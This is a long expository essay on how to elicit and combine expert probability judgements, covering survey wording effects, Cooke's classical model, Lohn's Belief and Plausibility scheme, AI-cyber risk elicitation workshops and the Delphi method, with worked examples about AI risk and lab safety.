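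The survey's question on arms control shows why it helps to ask about conditions. Most respondents wanted the United States to pursue agreements on weapons that use AI, 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "Other", and most of them explained that they supported agreements but had reservations. Some doubted that anyone could enforce the agreements, and some thought non-binding norms should come first. Without space to explain, these people would have had to choose an answer that misrepresented their views.

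### Percentages and "1 in X"

The question set asks for several probabilities, and how it asks for them can change the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, a survey of AI researchers, found that forecasts on every prediction question depended on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it asked about extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, it put some of the same questions to 912 members of the public, all college graduates, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

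Those answers looked sensible. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1 percent and the median expert at 6 percent, so the public's estimate fell in between. Karger first thought the institute could have saved effort by surveying people online instead.

The institute then went back to the same people with a list of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, the participants had to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

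| Question | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute's second question used a new format and also added a list of examples, several of them very unlikely. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of format, although people often cite it as a test of percentages against odds. A follow-up suggests that the examples caused part of the difference. Karger says that when the institute removed the examples with the lowest probabilities, several people chose the lowest number that remained. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups: percentages with and without examples, and "1 in X" with and without them.

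A decent argument for preferring the lower answers is that someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1 percent" because it is the smallest number people normally use with a percent sign. Karger says a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15 percent, by which she may well have meant "unlikely".

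But 1 in 30 million is not believable as a considered estimate either. It is a hundredth of the chance of dying from lightning. Suppose a participant saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance that worried experts were right to put the risk from AI at 3 percent. That alone would imply a risk of 3 in 100,000, which is 900 times higher than 1 in 30 million. Few members of the public can have good reason to be so sure that the experts are wrong. A participant who copies the smallest number on a list is not estimating the risk, and neither is one who writes 50 to mean "no idea".

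If a hundred events each have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, almost certainly none of them will, and nobody will learn from the outcomes whether the person who said "1 percent" was less accurate than the person who said "1 in a million". I am inclined to believe neither median.

The safer reading is that most participants had no stable number in mind for a risk this small and based their answers largely on the format and the examples.

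It is unclear whether the same thing happens to experts. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for them, because many had already thought about these risks, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a new format cut an AI expert's estimate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, no halt that caused a loss of 2 could pass the test above, because removing the entire risk would avoid an expected loss of only 0.3.

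A questionnaire can guard against this by using more than one format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends doing so when presenting risks to the public, and warns that people comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk. A fixed denominator, such as "how many chances in a million?", avoids that problem. The form can then restate the answer in another format for the respondent to check: "You wrote 2 percent. That is about the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a full pack. Is that what you meant?"

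Experts need such checks too. In the national security survey, 17 of the 111 respondents gave early, middle and late forecasts for advanced AI that were out of order, and two more gave them in reverse order. The researchers didn't go back to ask what these people had meant, though they could have used an online form to ask immediately.

### A prediction about colleagues is not a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute ran into a different problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects experts' forecasts about AI. One question described three versions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

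The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that respondents had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will give the same answer, so an expert who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer "about 100 percent".

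A panellist asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid" could give three different answers based on the same beliefs. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 10 percent to choose it. The average share they should expect is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent, but the most likely share is 10 percent. If they misread the question as asking for their own probability of rapid progress, they will answer 20 percent.

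The institute asked in this roundabout way so that it could score the forecasts and reward the good ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of such risks get feedback on their accuracy very slowly. Even in 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was "rapid", but a vote by the panel gives a definite result. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended the method on these grounds but agreed that the report should have made clear that a scenario only had to be the best match of three.

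By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. They now state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction describes the question accurately, but it can't show which question respondents thought they were answering. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, has said he misread the question.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Murphy replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the scenario look less ambitious than it did to Bouchard.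 Still, a fourth option for "less progress than any of these" would have been easy to add and would have shown how many panellists shared Bouchard's concern.

The institute could have gotten both a clear statement of belief and a scoreable forecast by asking two questions, "How likely is it that rapid progress will be the best match?" and "What share of the panel will say that it was?" Surveys about halts also need to ask separately about respondents' own views and what they expect their colleagues to say. An AI researcher who expects 30 percent of colleagues to support a halt hasn't said whether they would support one themselves.

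## Structured expert elicitation

In structured expert elicitation, an analyst spends hours with each of a few specialists and may also test their judgment. Even a good questionnaire can't show whether a researcher who puts a risk at 5 percent is better at judging such things than one who puts it at 50.

Structured expert elicitation developed in nuclear safety. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement. The commission found that its experts disagreed widely, so it had to ask whose judgement to trust and how to combine their answers.

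### From choosing experts to a final answer

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to fund the bird-flu research described earlier and wants to know how often laboratory workers catch the viruses they study.

The ministry first has to choose its experts. Morgan looks for people who between them hold every major view in the field, rather than the representative sample a pollster needs. The ministry might pick eight, including virologists, safety inspectors and at least one critic of the research. Asking virologists to name the best among themselves is a poor way to choose. In six panels that Colson and Cooke discuss, peer ratings tracked experience and publications but not performance.

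The next step is to define the quantity. "How many infections acquired in high-containment flu laboratories will be on public record for 2027 to 2036?" is better than "the risk of an escape", which is too vague, because somebody could eventually count the infections. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also favours quantities that an expert could observe directly. The analyst then has to specify the background conditions. For example, Morgan rules out ice storms, terrorist attacks and presidential motorcades before asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport takes.

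In training before the real questions, the experts practise giving ranges and see how often the truth falls outside them, which is usually too often. Morgan cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people's ranges were generally too narrow. Physicists have the same problem, and for over two decades the official range for the speed of light excluded the value they now accept. The response format also affects calibration. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report that 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

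The interviewer then asks for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. Morgan's colleague first says that the drive takes 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes.

Experts also have to argue against their own answers. An interviewer might say to the virologist, "Suppose the true number turns out to be above your maximum. What happened?" Morgan brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out studies that conflict with what the expert has said. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often the expert knows it and distrusts it, perhaps because of how the researchers calibrated their instruments. This exchange may be more useful than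 the number for interpreting an expert's hedge.

In many protocols, the experts then discuss their estimates and give a final answer. Analysts largely agree on these steps, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* combines several protocols into a similar seven-step procedure. However, *Reference Case Methods* found that almost every choice of method has little empirical support.

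### Whether experts talk, and whose answers count

Three widely used protocols differ mainly in how they treat discussion and weights.

| Protocol | Do the experts discuss their answers? | How does the panel's answer emerge? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield method (SHELF) | Yes, after each has made a private judgement | The experts agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help |
| IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") | Yes, between two private estimates | The analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights |
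| Cooke's classical model | Not as part of the method | The analyst weights each expert by their score on test questions |

In SHELF, the group decides what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This gives a ministry one usable answer, but the ministry loses the record of the disagreement behind it unless it also keeps the experts' private judgements. In IDEA, which adapts the Delphi method, experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree.

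Group discussion can make experts more uncertain rather than overconfident, as in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays. But a talkative or senior expert can pull a group towards a bad answer, and averaging the answers afterwards won't correct the error.

### How the classical model scores experts

In Roger Cooke's model, the analyst first asks the experts test questions whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For the virologists, these might concern unpublished accident records. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field.

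For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which create four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values should fall into these bins, in that order.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If N is the number of questions, s the share of true values that landed in a bin and p the share that should have, then

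T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

An empty bin adds nothing. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, so a high score is good.

Suppose a cautious virologist answers ten test questions and the true values fall 0, 5, 5, 0 across the bins. Then T = 20 × (0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)) = 2.1, and the score is about 0.55. A bolder colleague claims to be 90 percent sure each time but is wrong six times out of ten, with the true values falling 3, 2, 2, 3. Now T = 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444) = 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

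The cautious virologist may have scored well just by giving enormous ranges. The information score is there to penalise this. The analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. If r is the fraction of this background range that a bin covers, then

information = the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r)

The analyst averages the result over the test questions. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. The cautious virologist answers 25, 50 and 75, so each bin covers a quarter of the range, and the information score is 0.37. The bold one answers 40, 50 and 60 and scores 1.15. Suppose also that their ranges have these relative widths on every question, and that a third expert is as precise as the bold one and as well calibrated as the cautious one. The weights are then as follows.

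| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 24.3% |
| Bold | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Precise and well calibrated | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 75.5% |

Missing six times out of ten lowers the bold virologist's weight by a factor of about 300, whereas giving ranges two and a half times as wide lowers the cautious one's by a factor of three. Colson and Cooke note the same imbalance in practice, with information scores within a study typically differing by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude. Analysts usually also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts who score below it.

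Extreme hedging eventually lowers an expert's calibration score. If all fifty true values fell within the cautious virologist's ranges, the score would drop to about 0.015, because ranges that are right 90 percent of the time should miss about five of them.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated what invasive species cost the Great Lakes. The experts' calibration scores on 13 test questions ranged from less than one in a hundred million to 0.45. The classical model gave all the weight to two of the experts. This weighted panel scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine. The two methods gave similar central estimates, but the simple average's ranges were about a third wider.

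That comparison favors the weighted panel because the analysts scored it on the same questions they had used to choose the weights. A fairer test holds some questions back. With ten questions, an analyst can calculate the weights from eight, test the panel on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the pair. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, did this for 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom had calibration scores above 0.05. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

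Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information, which is the score the model uses. On calibration alone, they did slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They won overall because their ranges were narrower. Somebody planning hospital budgets might welcome narrower ranges, but a ministry worried about a pandemic cares most about the upper end of the range and might reasonably prefer the wider one.

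Two other results in the same paper are harder to dismiss. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times, to see how much the experts' scores would differ if none were really better than the others. Of the 49 real panels, 20 had an average calibration score above 95 percent of their shuffled versions, compared with the 2 or 3 expected by chance. The weighted panels' central estimates also had 58 percent less error than a simple average of the experts' central estimates, while pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced the error by only 29 percent.

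The dispute has lasted because researchers can rarely check how well experts answered the questions that matter. They later observed the quantities of interest for only 2 of the 45 older studies that Colson and Cooke mention. Rae and Alexander (2017) summarise the main disagreement in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that test questions mostly reward skill at describing probabilities, so a well-calibrated expert who knows little may outrank one who knows a lot. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration doesn't carry over to the real questions.

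Calleo points out that the formula assumes the test questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then make an expert wrong on many questions at once. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

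The evidence supports testing experts and giving very little weight to those who do terribly, but not treating a score of 0.5 as much better than one of 0.3. A careful analyst would publish the weighted and unweighted results together.

### What happens to ambivalence

All three protocols record uncertainty as the width of a range, which doesn't measure ambivalence. The width can also mislead, because an expert who dislikes what their estimates imply may widen a range out of reluctance. Asking the expert what evidence would narrow the range should reveal this.

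Experts do discuss their values when given room to. In the flame-retardant study, *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, some participants made an ethical case for restricting the chemicals without waiting for proof of toxicity, an argument that no probability could have conveyed. An interviewer who already has an expert's attention for several hours can easily add separate questions about the benefits, the harms and the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a halt.

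### Testing whether scientists have probabilities to give

Elicitation assumes that an expert's uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption with a version of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg.

Urn A contains five red and five blue balls, and urn B contains ten balls in an unknown mixture of red and blue. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies that they put the chance of red at 50 percent in both. But they would rather bet on red from urn A than from urn B. No single probability of drawing red from urn B is consistent with all these choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds "ambiguity aversion". The term doesn't refer to ambiguous wording, and a person can be ambiguity averse without being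 ambivalent.

Millner and colleagues asked 29 climate scientists for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They then offered each scientist bets. For example, a scientist whose 50th percentile was 3°C, and who didn't mind whether they bet on more or less than 3°C, would choose between winning $50 if a ball from a half-red urn was red and winning $50 if the true value was above 3°C. A scientist who believed their own estimate should have been indifferent between the two. The researchers offered similar bets at the other two percentiles and also gave each scientist the original puzzle.

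Five of the 29 (17 percent) made choices about the climate that no probabilities could explain, and nine (31 percent) did so with the urns. Three of those nine (33 percent) were also inconsistent about the climate, compared with two of the other 20 (10 percent). Millner and colleagues take this as a sign that unknown odds caused the inconsistency. The evidence for that is weak, since it rests on five people and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time (P = 0.083). The evidence was stronger for bets at the 95th percentile (P = 0.045), where the climate record is least informative.

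The width of the scientists' ranges did not predict who would be inconsistent (P = 0.574), although a connection could easily go undetected in a sample this small. A narrow range doesn't prove that an expert trusts the odds behind it.

Most of the scientists behaved as if they had probabilities. But Millner and colleagues chose an unusually well-studied quantity, and they expect more trouble with less-studied ones. An AI researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of some milestone next year could face the same test: "Would you rather bet on that, or on drawing one of 5 red balls from an urn of 100?" The question is less useful for human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect on the bet.

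### Belief and plausibility instead of one number

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks AI risk needs a different vocabulary. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one, but you know only that between one and four of the six sides have a star.

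Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", meaning whatever the evidence against it hasn't ruled out. An expert can express both by dividing 100 percent among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N).

| Case | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
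|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The last two experts would both write "25 percent" on a survey, but a minister could learn much more by commissioning research in the last expert's field than in the other's. The scheme could also explain some disagreements. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows they could in principle have had the same Belief in a catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it and how much remained unknown.

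One argument for keeping probabilities is that a minister needs them to act. The test for a halt in the previous section compares the reduction in risk with what would be lost by halting. A minister could cite an expert whose Belief is 0.1 percent and whose Plausibility is 99.7 percent in support of almost any decision.

Lohn's formula for converting to probability also assumes that the unknown sides of the die resemble the known ones. Someone who gave each unknown side an even chance of having a star would get 42 percent for the die instead of 33, and about 50 percent for the expert who knows almost nothing. It is also unclear what "0.3 percent of the evidence" means outside a game in which one can count the sides.

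Combining experts' judgments makes matters worse. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining percentages represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

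Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask "How strong is the evidence that this will happen?" and "How strong is the evidence that it won't?" The answers distinguish experts with strong evidence on both sides from those with hardly any, just as separate ratings of good and bad distinguish ambivalence from indifference. These questions are worth asking even if nobody uses the answers to calculate a Belief.

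### Two elicitations on AI and cyberattacks

Researchers have started to use structured elicitation on AI, mostly for risks they can break into steps. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) counts AI-enabled cyberattacks among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour IDEA workshop on one step of an attack. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would build and deploy working malware. They received a starting figure of 25 percent without AI. They then saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and estimated the probability if each was the hardest that the group's AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that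 could solve the hardest puzzles. Because the estimates are tied to a model's abilities rather than a date, they remain usable as models improve.

Only seven experts finished, and the researchers discarded answers from two people who had misread the question. The rest still had to guess at details, such as how good the company's defences were and whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time.

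The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. Group A thought a model that could solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while group B thought real malware development was much messier than any puzzle. For the fourth puzzle, group A's average estimate rose from 52 to 58 percent after discussion, while group B's stayed at about 33 percent. One member of group A raised their estimate from 40 to 55 percent after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60. With three people in one group and two in the other, this proves little about discussion in general. But if the workshop had included only group A, its organisers would have seen agreement that depended partly on who took part.

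Discussion also seems to have corrected an error. For the easiest puzzle, one expert started at 75 percent and then came down to 30, while everyone else had started between 25 and 35.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. For a ransomware attack on a smaller company, a full set of answers required estimates of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that this four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence, and that experts worked in their own time to avoid fatigue.

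If experts were good at judging their own ignorance, those far from the group's average might be expected to give wider ranges. Some did and others didn't. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The group could be wrong, and a lone dissenter could be right to be confident. Even so, two experts who give equally wide ranges may not be equally unsure.

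The researchers also put some of the questions to an AI model playing five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Its estimates were also less uncertain than the humans'. Because all five personas came from one model, their agreement shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from either panel, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

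### When there is nothing to test experts on

Morgan thinks elicitation is worthwhile when a decision can't wait for the research that would settle the question, and when some people can predict the answer. The second condition is harder to meet the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave. We can reasonably ask a virologist whether a virus spreads between ferrets, but there may be no one we can reasonably ask whether China would obey a halt on AI research, even though the value of the halt depends on the answer.

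Morgan wants each expert to give numbers but generally prefers to show their answers side by side, because a combined figure may represent nobody's view if the experts have different theories of how the world works.

The classical model is especially hard to apply to an unprecedented catastrophe because no test question resembles such an event. Colson and Cooke's own advice strengthens this objection. If skill at guessing the population of Venice doesn't carry over to virology, skill at predicting next year's cyberattacks may not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

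Breaking the catastrophe into familiar steps helps only partly. It shows where experts disagree, and some steps do have test questions. But in an experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, probabilities calculated from their parts were no better calibrated than those people judged directly. Errors can also multiply. If an expert overstates the probability of each of five steps by 20 percent, the final probability will be about two and a half times too high.

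Wright and colleagues say that for events in the far future, an analyst can only check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 4 percent chance by 2100 has made a mistake, whether or not a catastrophe happens. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. Test scores are a good reason to give less weight to a badly overconfident expert's forecasts of next year's cyberattacks. But for the probability of extinction, a government would do better to publish each expert's estimate, reasons and test scores without weighting the estimates.

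## The Delphi method and other panels that revise their answers

In the Delphi method, experts answer a question, see what the others answered without knowing who said what, and then answer again. This gives the experts part of the job of making sense of their differences, which would otherwise fall to the minister who receives their estimates. The second answers are usually closer together than the first, but researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether they are also better.

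### The bomb experiment

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe an early trial they had run about a decade before. Their aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". They asked the experts to take the place of a Soviet planner and estimate how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs would give an even chance of holding American munitions output over two years to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

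According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven panelists were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. None of these fields covers the whole question. An economist may know which industries the others depend on, but not how much of a steel mill one bomb would destroy.

Dalkey and Helmer questioned the experts in five rounds, about a week apart. In the first, the estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Dalkey and Helmer also asked the experts how they had reached their figures, what they had taken into account and what else they would like to know. In later rounds, they passed this material around without names. By the end, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360, and the highest was little more than twice the lowest, compared with a hundred times in the first round.

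Nobody could check the final range against a true answer. The experts may have converged because they learned from one another. But the experimenters chose which facts and considerations to pass on, so they may have caused part of the agreement themselves.

RAND later settled on a more standard routine. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four questionnaires built around the interquartile range, the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Suppose eight virologists estimate how many laboratory infections will occur in ten years and answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 40. The median is 4.5 and the interquartile range runs from 2.5 to 7. In the second round, everyone sees these figures, and anyone whose answer is outside the range must defend or change it. In the third round, the panel reads the defences and can reply to them. Everyone gives a final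 answer in the fourth.

About half of any panel will fall outside the interquartile range, so the rule applies to many people who aren't cranks. The virologist who answered 40 has to write a justification, while the one who answered 5 does not. An expert who picks a middling answer because she is torn never has to say so, and one who is tired of defending an unusual answer can stop by moving towards the middle.

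Organisers have since changed nearly every detail of the Delphi method. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists four components that a Delphi study needs: anonymity, repeated rounds, a statistical summary of the group's answers, and controlled feedback between rounds. The feedback can be a median, a list of individual estimates or a set of arguments, and the choice matters a good deal.

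### When a panel counts as agreeing

Medical researchers now use the method more than the military does, often to decide what doctors should recommend when trials have not settled the question. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) note in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that researchers then use the group's consensus as a form of evidence. This requires a definition of consensus, and there is no standard one.

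The simplest rule for consensus requires a certain percentage of the panel to give similar answers, for example 75 percent choosing 7, 8 or 9 on a scale from 1 to 9. Another requires a narrow interquartile range, perhaps no more than 2 points. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies, of which 98 set out to assess consensus and only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75 percent.

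Suppose ten AI researchers rate the statement "Governments should halt this research" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The table applies both rules to four possible panels. The percentage rule requires at least 75 percent of the answers to fall in a single range, either 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9.

| Answers | Median | 75 percent in one third of the scale? | Interquartile range of 2 or less? |
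|---|---|---|---|
| Five 2s and five 8s | 5 | No (50%) | No (6) |
| Ten 5s | 5 | Yes (100%) | Yes (0) |
| Two 2s and eight 8s | 8 | Yes (80%) | Yes (0) |
| Five 6s and five 7s | 6.5 | No (50%) | Yes (1) |

The first two panels have the same median and mean. A minister who was given only "median 5" would think that researchers had no strong view on a halt, although everyone in the first panel had one. The minister would also not see that ordering a halt could bring strong opposition from the first panel's five opponents, whereas the second panel might accept either decision. No consensus rule can distinguish whether the ten people who answered 5 are indifferent or torn.

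Two of the ten researchers in the third panel strongly disagree with the other eight, yet the panel passes both tests, and its interquartile range of zero suggests perfect agreement. Some medical panels guard against this with a double rule, under which at least 70 percent of members must choose 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 percent may choose 1 to 3. The third panel would fail this rule because 20 percent of its members chose 2. Everyone in the fourth panel mildly agrees, but the panel fails the percentage rule because the boundary between 6 and 7 splits the group down the middle.

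The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, used in medicine, does include a test for split panels, but it gives them the same label as lukewarm ones. Doctors rate a treatment from 1 to 9, and the treatment is classed as "uncertain" if the median lies between 4 and 6 or if the panel disagrees sharply. The first two panels would both be classed as "uncertain", and a reader would need the individual ratings to see that only one of them was divided.

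Another approach is to end the rounds when the answers stop changing. In a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer count how many answers would have to move to turn one round's distribution into the next, and treat a change of less than 15 percent as stable. If one of ten panellists moves from 2 to 3, the change is 10 percent and the panel can stop. If two do, it is 20 percent and another round follows. A panel split evenly between 2 and 8 can pass this test, so the test is better suited to lasting disagreements. But it compares only the totals for each answer. If one researcher moves from 2 to 8 and another moves from 8 to 2, the measured change is zero, even though both have reversed their recommendations.

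Organisers should choose their rule for what counts as consensus before the first round, because someone who has already seen the answers can usually find a reasonable-sounding rule to justify either declaring a consensus or denying one.

### Who changes their answer, and why

RAND's researchers soon noticed that panels nearly always converge. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide spread of answers usually narrowed with each round. In a few exercises, the answers gathered around two values instead of one.

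Whether convergence makes a panel more accurate depends on who moves. Suppose the true value is 40, three panellists say 40 and four say 80. The median is 80 and the mean is about 63. If everyone moves halfway to the median, the three who were right go up to 60 and the four who were wrong stay at 80. The spread halves, but the mean rises to about 71, further from the truth. If instead the three stay at 40 and the four come down to 60, the spread also halves, but the mean falls to about 51. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) study such groups in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. Opinion change is virtuous in this sense only if the people who are wrong move more than the people who are right.

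*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) compared groups that received a statistical summary of other members' answers, groups that received written reasons, and a control group that only answered again. Accuracy improved in both feedback conditions but not in the control group, so the gain did not come merely from having time to think. People whose first answers were more accurate also changed them less.

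In the same experiment, the majority strongly influenced the minority even when the majority was wrong, whether people saw numbers or reasons. People's confidence had no clear relation to how much they changed their answers. This is a danger for panels on catastrophic risk because, in a table of answers, a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed looks the same as one who has made a mistake.

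Reasons may make people more selective about when they change their forecasts. An earlier experiment, *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (Rowe and Wright, 1996), found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received statistics or nothing, but tended to move towards the right answer when they did. A virologist who sees only the median learns just that she is in the minority, while a reason such as "two of the three known escapes went unreported for a year" gives her something she can check.

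People can feel pressure to conform even when answers are anonymous. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory experiment in which social influence was substantial even though participants saw only a summary of others' answers and had an incentive to admit when they did not know. Bolger and Wright review the psychological literature in *Improving the Delphi process* and find that some pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi panels. They warn that panellists may read confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. An organiser who circulates each answer with the expert's stated confidence could therefore restore the influence of dominant personalities, which anonymity was meant to remove.

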